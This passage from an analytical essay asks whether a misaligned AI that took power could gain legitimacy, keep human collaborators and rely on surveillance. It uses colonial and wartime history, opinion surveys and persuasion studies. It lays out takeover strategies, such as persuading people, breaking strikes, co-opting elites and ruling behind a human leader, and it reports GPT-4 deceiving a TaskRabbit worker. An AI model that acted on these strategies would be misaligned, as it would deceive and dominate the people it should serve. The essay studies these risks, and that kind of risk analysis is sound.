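Japan's colonies are a closer comparison. Japan acquired Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Koreans resisted more than the Taiwanese did, and held mass protests for independence in 1919. In Hechter's comparison, resistance was weaker where government was fairer and local elites had better opportunities. The comparison also suggests that resistance is greatest in the early years of foreign rule, whereas Edelstein expects people to lose patience as an occupation goes on. If Hechter is right, an AI would face the most resistance early on, when it most needed human workers,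 but could expect that resistance to decline.

Comparing Taiwan and Korea can't settle the question, though, because the two colonies differed in other ways. Korea had been a kingdom with its own court and officials, while Taiwan had been an outlying part of China. Japan also crushed armed resistance in Taiwan and held households responsible for their neighbours' offences. Some of the later calm there may have been acquiescence out of fear rather than acceptance of Japanese rule as legitimate.

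Even if fair government earns legitimacy, foreign rulers seldom try it. Hechter concedes in the book's *Conclusion* (2014) that their record has often been lamentable. Colonial powers wanted markets, labour and raw materials, and occupiers usually want strategic or economic gains. Because occupiers don't expect to stay, they have little reason to invest in government that would win people over. Hechter expects rulers who come to exploit a population to meet resistance instead of gaining legitimacy.

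Like Olson's stationary bandit, an AI that meant to stay would have more reason to invest, at least while it needed people. But a misaligned AI might want to build many data centres, and fair procedures would prevent it from confiscating a village's farmland just because it wanted to build one there.

The theory may also work only where local government has already failed. Genoa turned to an outsider because its own families couldn't keep the peace, and universities do the same when a department can't manage itself. People in these cases compared the outsider with disorder. If an AI took over a well-run country, people would compare it with a working government, which is a harder standard to meet.

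Many people are dissatisfied even in well-run countries. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, only 31 per cent of people felt their political system gave people like them a say in what the government did. An AI ruler would deprive the rest of influence they don't think they have. But people who complain that their vote counts for little may still object to losing it.

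### Would an AI's decisions be fair?

The same survey asked how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts answers of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as confident. These are the averages across member countries:

| Expected result of government AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
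| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human control of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People therefore expect AI to do better on Hechter's test of effectiveness than on his test of fairness, although fewer than half are confident about either. The most common answer, given by 35 per cent, was that they were confident about none of the six.

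In some respects an AI could be fairer than human officials. It wouldn't take bribes or favour relatives, and it could apply the same rule to every tax return. It might also have time to listen to everyone. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue and a display showed them beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 participants, using the display made people see decisions as more legitimate, even though all of them encountered decisions that went against their preferences. However, the AI in this experiment was helping people understand one another rather than ruling them.

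People also need some way to challenge a decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare claims and bail. Describing the efficiency gains from AI increased people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, that citizens couldn't contest them, or that the government had become too dependent on the system to go back. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which good early results encourage governments to hand over more tasks until people notice what they have lost.

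All three problems would be worse under an AI ruler. It might have good reason to hide how it made decisions, and the purpose of a takeover would be to make its rule irreversible. It could set up courts of appeal, but if the judges were copies of the system that made the original decision, they would share its goals. They could correct a miscalculated tax bill, but couldn't be expected to rule that the AI had no right to collect the tax.

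An AI could therefore be scrupulously fair in thousands of small matters while refusing to discuss whether it should be in charge. Whether that would satisfy people is uncertain. Most citizens deal with government mainly through permits, benefits and fines, and Hechter's theory implies that decent treatment there could be enough. However, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies on public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in which people consistently judged fully autonomous AI decisions illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported a human decision-maker.

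Good results might also lose their effect as people got used to them. If an AI cured cancer in its second year of rule, people might take this for granted by the fifth. Levi reports research suggesting that expectations explain trust in government better than the quality of services does. Rural people with poor services sometimes trust their government more than people with fairly good ones.

### Do people want AI to govern?

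Some surveys seem to suggest that AI rule would be popular. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of online discussions in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives, and that 37 per cent agree AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

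Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in a survey round with 1,052 participants, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do the same. Participants rated each separately, so these figures don't show how many people trusted the chatbot more. The Collective Intelligence Project has elsewhere put the chatbot figure at 50 per cent. Participants also joined through an online platform, which probably left out many people who avoid such technology.

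Only 3.7 per cent of participants in the project's research were willing to let AI make the choice, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026). Ten times as many thought it could choose better than their representatives.

American surveys have found a similar gap between thinking AI is capable and trusting it with political decisions. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reported that 52 per cent of 1,110 adult citizens thought AI was better at thinking than President Trump, and 19 per cent thought it was worse. The figures for Joe Biden were 51 and 17 per cent. Yet when YouGov asked 1,287 adults in December 2025 what they would not trust AI to do even in principle, 63 per cent chose making political decisions.

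In July and August 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 American adults about more specific decisions for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, between 45 and 54 per cent didn't want AI involved at all. Europeans may feel much the same. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 per cent preferred a human boss to a flawless AI.

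People seem more willing to share power with AI than to surrender it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. It also notes that support for an "AI mayor" in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, fell in later elections.

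People's approval of AI as an adviser is weak evidence that they would accept it as a ruler, because they can ignore an adviser. People who dislike a chatbot's answer can close the window or try a competitor's product, and this freedom may be part of why they trust chatbots. The surveys on government AI also assume a government that voters can remove. None of them included a question about whether people would accept an AI that had taken power and couldn't be dismissed.

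For the same reason, the surveys don't prove that people would reject such a ruler after living under it for some years. But familiarity alone doesn't seem to build confidence. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of American adults in the Rutgers surveys who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, while the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent.

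The average stayed steady while confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in the same period, so people may have been judging AI partly by who they thought controlled it. If so, a ruling AI might gain some acceptance by governing behind a popular human leader, and lose it when people realised the AI was in charge.

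### Could an AI talk people into it?

An AI ruler could try to change public opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

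The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Supplying a lot of information worked best, and the most persuasive systems made about 22 checkable claims per conversation.

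When the models gave more information, they also made more errors. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. An AI that had really cured diseases and ended poverty might make a strong case for itself without lying.

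These results may understate what an AI ruler could do. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the study found that larger models and better training both increased persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to have long political conversations outside an experiment, but an AI that ran the schools, the news and the workplace would have their attention anyway. It could also silence anyone arguing the other side.

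However, the participants mostly changed their minds about issues such as taxes or transport. Accepting a ruler that has taken away your country's independence is a much bigger step, and people might discount anything the ruler said in its own favour. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people also retained only 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. If the same proportion of the 15.9-point effect lasted, about six points would remain. An AI could repeat the conversation every week, but people might stop listening.

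Whether beliefs produced this way amount to legitimacy depends on what legitimacy means. If it means only that people believe a ruler has the right to rule, the source of the belief doesn't matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued instead that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. By this standard, an AI that controlled what people heard could never show that it was legitimate, however sincerely they believed it was.

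A misaligned AI might not care about Williams's standard, but it would care whether people's belief in its legitimacy survived hardship. Levi and the political scientist John Ahlquist studied dockworkers' unions whose members elected their leaders, voted on contracts and argued openly about what the union should do. Some of these members later refused to load ships in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria or at apartheid, risking their pay, jobs and even prison. Levi attributes this willingness partly to the debates, which gave members shared principles and led even those who lost a vote to go along with the result. An AI could allow similar debates about its rule, but it might lose them. If it allowed only its own side to speak, people would have no practice in defending its rule against good objections.

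The AI might also struggle to tell whether people saw its rule as legitimate. Levi cites the economist Timur Kuran's point that people's real view of a regime's legitimacy becomes apparent only while they are overthrowing it, because until then they have good reason to hide their opinions. People who feared an AI would tell it that they approved, and so would people who really did. Unless the AI could tell the two groups apart, it would have to keep spending resources on enforcement against both.

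## Who would work for an AI ruler, and for how long?

Until machines could enforce its orders, an AI that doubted people's loyalty would need human police officers and guards, as well as the engineers and miners it already relied on. All of them would be collaborators in the neutral sense that the AI's control would depend on their work. Outsiders have often governed large populations with very few staff of their own by getting local people to do most of the governing.

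### How few outsiders it takes

Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* counts 168,000 Britons living in India in 1931, when they ruled a population approaching 300 million.

| British in India, 1931 | Number | Inhabitants for each one |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 168,000 | about 1,800 |
| Army and police | 60,000 | about 5,000 |
| Civil government | 4,000 | about 75,000 |

Even fewer people held the most senior administrative posts. The Indian Civil Service, which was overwhelmingly British until the twentieth century, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. Indian clerks, constables and soldiers did most of the work under them.

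Hitler admired this arrangement but wrongly attributed Britain's success to racial superiority. The historian Richard Evans, reviewing Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* in the London Review of Books, describes how Hitler planned to rule Russia "with a handful of men", as the English ruled India. When German troops invaded Ukraine in 1941, many people who had suffered under Stalin greeted them with bread and salt. Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied East, wanted to create independent states there, but Hitler and Himmler would not share power with people they considered subhuman. One of Rosenberg's aides later wrote that the Germans had taken a year to turn a friendly population into partisans.

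In France, Germany worked through the existing government. According to Yad Vashem's *French Police*, the entire French police force, about 100,000 officers, worked under the collaborating government at Vichy. That was roughly one officer for every 400 people. The police kept order for the Germans, registered Jews for deportation, confiscated their property, ran camps and escorted trains to the German border.

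At the French ratio, policing eight billion people would take 20 million officers. At the ratio of British soldiers, police and civil officials to Indians, the AI would need about 1.7 million agents of its own. These figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an AI would lack help with physical tasks. Its copies could do the paperwork of any number of civil servants, but arresting somebody or guarding a power station would take a person or a robot.

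### Why people help

Local people can inform an occupier about resisters, work as its officials and police, and explain how things work in each place. They do so for many reasons, often several at once.

Some people work for an occupier because they gain from it. In Western Europe, Germany dictated economic terms that heavily favoured itself, but Roshwald points out in *Occupied* that these terms still gave manufacturers, farmers and administrators reasons to cooperate. Others hope to protect their community. Denmark supplied Germany with food, weapons and machines, and in return its king, parliament, courts and police at first stayed in place. A Danish official could reasonably think that somebody worse would take over if they resigned.

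Conviction and ambition can also lead people, even nationalists, to collaborate. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* argues that political rivalry within France helps explain why nationalism there didn't reliably produce resistance. Monteiro and Kocher's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* uses a database of that violence and reports, as a preliminary finding, that both German repression and French resistance depended on how many extremists of the left and right lived in a place. This fits many historians' view that the French right used German protection to attack the French left. An AI could likewise find recruits among people who disliked it but hated their political opponents more.

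Fear matters most for leaders who stand to lose by helping. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 occupations between 1815 and 2003, starts from the idea that local elites expect punishment at home and abroad if they do what an occupier wants. The occupier can respond by giving them only two choices, to comply or refuse, which separates the bitterly opposed from the merely reluctant. Its main case is Japan, where the Americans pressed politicians to accept changes of regime, economic policy and armament.

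A person who collaborates in one way may resist in another. Some Jews escaped the mass arrests in Paris in July 1942 because French police officers warned them. An AI that relied on human police would face the same risk.

### Did French government reduce resistance?

After defeating France in 1940, Germany occupied the north and west directly and left much of the south to the Vichy government. This division can be used to test whether an occupier meets less resistance when local people govern. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) treated the line's position as locally arbitrary, so they could compare municipalities just on either side of it, much as the Philippine aid study did with its poverty threshold.

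Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attribute this to co-optation, or giving potential opponents a share in power. Groups that gained authority under Vichy were less likely to resist, while violence was worse in places dominated by groups that Vichy excluded.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016) reply in *Lines of Demarcation* that the line was not drawn at random, because the Germans placed it partly to keep in their own zone the strategic double-track railways they used to move troops. Those railways were also prime targets for the Resistance, which was coordinating its sabotage with the Allies. Within 20 kilometres of the line, municipalities on the German side had on average nearly three times as much double-track railway as those on the Vichy side.

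To separate the effect of railways from the effect of government, Kocher and Monteiro repeated the comparison using Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage counts. These are the average numbers of incidents per municipality within 20 kilometres of the line:

| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In both zones, sabotage was many times more common along the railways than elsewhere. The differences between zones were small enough to be due to chance. In a further check that included armed attacks as well as sabotage, 45 of 50 estimates showed no statistically clear difference between zones. *Lines of Demarcation* concludes that a natural experiment is only as trustworthy as the historical research behind it.

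The criticism seriously weakens the original finding, but it doesn't prove that French government had no effect. The comparison should be most reliable very close to the line, but only 27 municipalities within five kilometres of it had a double-track railway. Those in the German zone averaged about 1.9 armed attacks, compared with 0.4 in the Vichy zone. With so few municipalities, that gap could be due to chance or to a real difference between the zones.

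The study also doesn't compare rule with collaborators to rule without them, since French police worked for the Germans in both zones. Even if the Vichy government did nothing to calm the public, it spared Germany from having to find 100,000 police officers. An AI that left presidents and mayors in office might similarly avoid having to recruit its own police, but still face sabotage of its power lines.

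The help did not last. In the summer of 1943, partisans stepped up their attacks on both the Germans and the French police. Yad Vashem records that the police eventually stopped arresting Jews, and that the Gestapo took over the Drancy camp from its French administrators. Germans and a French fascist militia then carried out the arrests. By then Germany was losing the war, and anyone who had worked for it had to think about who would govern France next. If an AI controlled the whole world, no approaching army would make its collaborators reconsider, so they might work for it longer.

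### The allies of Cortés

The best-known use of history in the debate about AI takeover also concerns collaborators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) for AI Impacts. He argues that a small force with only a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a very large population.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million. As he marched inland, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors and about 1,000 Spaniards, who made up about 1 per cent of the army that won.

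Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He took the emperor hostage, gave orders through him for months, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He too relied on local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

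Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors combined somewhat better technology with greater diplomatic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. An AI might start by advising one side in a human conflict. If that side won, the AI could become the real ruler and use the people who obeyed it to put down those who didn't. Its first collaborators might not realise they were helping an AI take power.

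Matthew Barnett, who also argues that AIs would do better to trade than to fight, objected that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war, and struck the Aztecs during Cortés's campaign. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered if 90 per cent of their opponents had died. But losing 90 per cent of its people reduces a society's ability to fight by more than 90 per cent, because chains of command and food supplies collapse too. And Afonso captured ports but did not try to govern empires.

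After this exchange, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may need a period of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo is not a historian and accepts that the cases prove nothing about AI. The cases are better evidence about collaborators than about how large an advantage a conqueror needs. However much disease helped the Spaniards, they could not have fought or governed without local help. But disorder may have made that help easier to find, and an AI trying to recruit people in stable countries might get fewer offers of help.

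The Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, including the allies' lands. Yet the people of Tlaxcala, who had sheltered Cortés after a defeat, kept a favoured status. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter adds that the Spaniards at first didn't speak the local languages, so they worked through local elites and kept existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They went on needing people who could run those systems, whereas an AI might need its allies for only a few years.

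Collaborators can also change sides. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he couldn't retake the capital, his followers grew discouraged, and he retreated. By then the Spaniards had other local allies and firmly controlled the country.

### Who might help an AI?

An AI could hire many people without asking for their loyalty. Someone who collects a parcel for an unknown client doesn't have to support the client's plans, or even know what they are. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, during a safety test, had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The model wrote that it had a visual impairment, and testers passed on its messages. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical errands.

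Other people might help out of affection. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested, some of whom had come to think of the old model as a friend, that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A ruling AI could give everyone a similar companion, which could then ask for favours. But complaining to a company is easy, and few of the protesters would have informed on their neighbours to get GPT-4o back.

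A smaller group might help on principle. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks digital intelligence will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. This view could make working for an AI seem honourable. But it doesn't imply support for an AI that seizes power by deception, and people who hope for a worthy successor might be especially disappointed by a bad one.

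Some people may simply do as they are told. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment from the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were the strongest electric shocks. The Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński published a version in 2023 in which a humanoid robot gave the orders. Nine in ten participants obeyed every order, the same share as when a human professor gave them.

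An earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba found that people were much more likely to obey a human than a robot. Participants had to keep renaming computer files for as long as 80 minutes, and could stop if they insisted. With a human experimenter, 86 per cent continued to the end, but with a small robot only 46 per cent did. In both studies, people could assume that a university was responsible for the robot. People would have no such reassurance about orders from an AI that had overthrown the government, although they might if a familiar manager passed the orders on.

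Shame would make recruitment harder. The historian Timothy Brook, whom Roshwald cites, observes that calling collaboration treachery assumes people should be loyal only to their nation. An AI's opponents would accuse its helpers of betraying humanity, which might be a more powerful charge than betraying a nation, or a vaguer one. Few people have ever had to weigh loyalty to humanity against a job. Many would feel more immediate loyalty to their children, and if an AI controlled food and medicine, working for it could look like the responsible choice for a parent.

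An AI ruler could also lose collaborators through its own conduct. The Germans in Ukraine lost willing helpers by treating them as disposable, and an AI's collaborators might suspect that it saw them the same way.

### Would the fear of replacement stop people?

One person's refusal to work for an AI ruler would achieve little, so people might collaborate even if they expected the AI to build robots that would replace them and leave them with nothing. Some might still refuse from the start because they expected that outcome.

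Suppose the AI offers an engineer a bonus worth 50 a year for five years, and she expects to lose 1,000 if it becomes self-sufficient. Refusing would forfeit 250, so it leaves her better off only if it reduces the chance of the later loss by more than 250/1,000, or 25 percentage points. If she is one of a million workers, her refusal changes that chance by almost nothing, because the AI can hire somebody else. She is therefore better off taking the money, even if she is certain that the loss will come.

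Refusal becomes still less attractive if the AI also imposes a penalty worth 100 on anyone who refuses, which raises the threshold to 35 points. The threshold also rises, even without the penalty, if she values everything 10 per cent less for each year she has to wait. If the AI pays the original bonus at the end of each year and the loss comes in ten years, the bonus is worth about 184 to her now and the loss about 349. Refusing is then better for her only if it lowers the risk by more than about 53 points.

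She might refuse on principle, or because she couldn't face her colleagues. Some people would, just as the dockworkers Levi studied gave up pay to protest against apartheid. Others might take the job because they hoped to be an exception, as the Tlaxcalans partly were. The AI would only need enough people with the right skills to accept.

The argument changes when very few workers are left. If ten technicians maintain the last machine that the AI can't operate, one refusal might well reduce the risk by more than 25 points. But the AI could afford to pay ten people far more each than it could pay a million. A bonus of 250 a year for five years would total 1,250, which is more than the loss, so a selfish technician would accept it no matter how much refusing would reduce the risk.

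### What changes when people act together

Suppose instead that 1,000 engineers each face the original offer. If at least 600 refuse, the chance that the AI becomes self-sufficient falls from 90 to 30 per cent. The table gives each engineer's expected result, counting both the bonus and the later loss:

| | Fewer than 600 refuse | 600 or more refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who works | −650 | −50 |
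| Engineer who refuses | −900 | −300 |

Everyone would be better off if 600 refused than if everyone worked. Yet within each column, an engineer does better by 250 by working than by refusing. If nobody else refuses, an engineer who does so loses 250 and protects no one, so it is sensible for each engineer to collaborate even though the result is disastrous for all of them.

An agreement can remove part of the problem. The engineers could sign a pledge that took effect only once 600 people had joined. Nobody would have to go first, and those who signed would lose nothing if too few others did. If exactly 600 refused to work, each would also have a selfish reason to keep refusing, because if one went back, the 90 per cent risk would return and that engineer's result would fall from −300 to −650.

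The agreement would be less stable if 700 refused. Any one of them could go back to work and collect the bonus without affecting the outcome, but if more than 100 did so, the strike would fail. Unions discourage this with strike pay, shared principles and pressure on people who cross the picket line. The French partisans used violence against the police who worked for the Germans.

An AI could try to keep people from organising. It could offer a larger bonus to the first few who broke the pledge, or give different groups different contracts so they had less in common. It could also spread work across several countries, so a strike in one would do little harm. If it could identify the organisers, it could buy them off or arrest them before they collected 600 signatures.

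Timing would also make it hard to organize strikes. Early in the dependence period, a strike by miners or power station workers could do great damage, but many people might still hope that the AI would keep its promises. As robots took over, more people would see what was coming and want to refuse, but fewer of them would still have any work to withhold.

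## Could surveillance replace the public's cooperation?

One reply to the sceptic is that an AI could rule without anyone else's consent if it knew exactly who its opponents were and had machines to enforce its orders. Human rulers have usually lacked that knowledge, but an AI might get it through surveillance. For example, engineers have to find one another before they can strike, and an AI that listened to their conversations might find them first.

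### Why armies depend on informers

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) describes an "identification problem" that arises when one side is too weak to fight in the open, so its fighters hide among civilians who either don't know who they are or won't tell. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants remained there, but that the government still kept half a million men in the region because it didn't know who the militants were. In Vietnam, American forces carried out nearly two million small operations between 1966 and 1968, and the CIA estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of them made contact with the enemy.

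A ruler who can't tell resisters from bystanders may punish whole villages instead. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that this often backfires, and that rulers do it because it is much cheaper than finding the right people. A small change to the earlier model of deterrence shows why it backfires. Suppose the penalty is *F*, and the ruler punishes a share *p* of resisters and a share *q* of bystanders. Someone who stays out of trouble then avoids an expected penalty of only

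(*p* − *q*)*F*.

If *F* is 200 and the ruler punishes 5 per cent of resisters and no bystanders, not resisting is worth 10. If the ruler punishes 5 per cent of each group, not resisting is worth nothing, and people may feel safer with the rebels.

A ruler needs names to punish selectively, and usually gets them from informers. As with aid, informing works best where the ruler already has control, because informers need protection from the rebels. The information a new ruler needs to gain control is therefore hard to get before the ruler has control.

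Surveillance might let an occupier do without informants, whom rebels can frighten into silence. But even a perfect record of what people do may not reveal which side they are on. Kalyvas describes how a rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The communists reported that 90 per cent of villagers supported them, and the village chief reported near-unanimous support for anti-communist candidates.

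Private messages can be just as ambiguous. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts they classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the Resistance and only 142 were sympathetic. Perhaps most people there did dislike the Resistance, but anyone who suspected that officials were reading the post had good reason to write as if they disliked it.

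### Digital surveillance in China

China is a useful place to study the effects of digital surveillance because the government introduced it in different places at different times. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) examined the Golden Shield Project, a police system that combined population databases with identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had completed the project's first phase by 2005, while about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups and found that counties with completed systems went on to spend 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method.

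The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Each detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than it otherwise would have. This almost doubled detentions, because the average was only 0.13. An average county has about 500,000 residents, so the cameras led to roughly one extra detention a year for every five million people. The records are incomplete, but they suggest a government with good information can change its methods of control without arresting many people.

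Xu also expected that a government that could identify its most determined opponents would spend less on keeping everyone else content. Welfare and agricultural spending did grow more slowly where the system was complete, and the overall saving on public benefits was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security. If an AI ruler made the same calculation, better surveillance would weaken its reason to make people prosperous.

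More arrests don't necessarily mean less unrest. Researchers also can't just compare places with more and less surveillance, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AI-tocracy* by looking at weather that makes protests more likely. They tested whether it had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI.

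An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government agencies. Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of them desk jobs.

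The result for facial recognition alone is only just distinguishable from chance in the basic version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI. The study concerns unrest that a change in the weather can prevent, which probably includes few carefully planned revolts.

The effects of surveillance may also fade. Xu found that by 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more activists than the others. Police might have run out of dissidents to arrest, or dissidents might have learned to hide. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life, but that they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. An AI that needed human workers for ten years couldn't assume that cameras would intimidate them as much in the tenth year as in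 the first.

China's government also had firm control before it installed these surveillance systems. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations, so it still relies on people. The Chinese studies therefore show that surveillance can strengthen an established ruler, but not that it could get a new one out of Kalyvas's trap.

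### Drones over Pakistan

The American drone programme in Pakistan is a better test of whether surveillance can replace cooperation, because the United States was watching areas that its army didn't control. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) found that the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme. The programme was associated with nine to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

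The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole decline. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Insurgents who thought a drone might target them found it hard to move around or communicate, and they trusted one another less. If that's right, an AI could disrupt a large resistance movement by attacking only a few of its members. But the United States had Pakistan's cooperation, so the campaign doesn't show what machines could do without local help.

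Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used daily wind conditions to separate the effect of strikes from that of whatever prompted them. Across Pakistan, the 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 seem to have increased terrorism over the following days and weeks, causing up to 19 per cent of all attacks in those years. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all of the results.

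Both findings could be true, because the first covers the area under the drones over several months and the second covers the whole country just after a strike. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, argue that strikes encourage militants to move their operations to cities, which would make the watched area quieter and other places more violent. If an AI watched everywhere, its opponents couldn't move somewhere unwatched. However, Mahmood and Jetter also found that a leading newspaper's articles about drones were angrier after strikes. Wider surveillance wouldn't prevent that anger, so surveillance may suppress resistance while the strikes still provoke it.

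### What Israel missed on 7 October 2023

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 but continued to watch the territory closely, with sensors inside it and barriers above and below ground along the border. On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed nearly 1,200 people, and the attackers took 251 hostages. The Israeli army's regional command had expected at worst about 70 attackers, crossing in two places. About 5,000 came, according to *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, Zitun's report on the army's inquiry.

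Israel already had much of the information it needed. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the domestic security agency, Shin Bet, had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but didn't consider it realistic. The army's inquiry found at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. Officers firmly believed that Hamas didn't want a large war and interpreted the signs accordingly, and Hamas used deception to encourage that belief. Confidence in the border barrier also led the army to station fewer troops behind it.

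The army concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. But IDA, an American defence research institute, says junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm several times and their superiors ignored them.

Major General Roni Numa, who investigated the failures of 7 October, thinks reliance on technology caused the intelligence disaster, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Ynetnews reports that Shin Bet's inquiry found its network of human sources in Gaza had weakened and sensors hadn't fully made up for the gaps. But the inquiry also concluded that fuller use of the existing sensors could have given the agency a better picture the night before the attack. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, criticise both the reliance on technical intelligence and the agencies'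 deference to the prime minister's assumptions. Three years later, Israel still has no independent account of the failures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*, and much of the evidence therefore comes from the organisations that failed.

An AI ruler could avoid some of these mistakes. It could examine everything its sensors collected, without relying on tired officers to decide which warnings to pass on. It would also watch from inside workplaces and homes, and its opponents would have no territory in which to train thousands of fighters.

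But Israel's central mistake was misjudging what its enemy would do, and an AI could make the same kind of mistake, for example by concluding from years of quiet that its workers had accepted its rule. Israel had sentries who disagreed with their commanders, whereas copies of one AI would probably share its assumptions, so even a million of them might overlook the same thing.

### What would it cost to listen to everyone?

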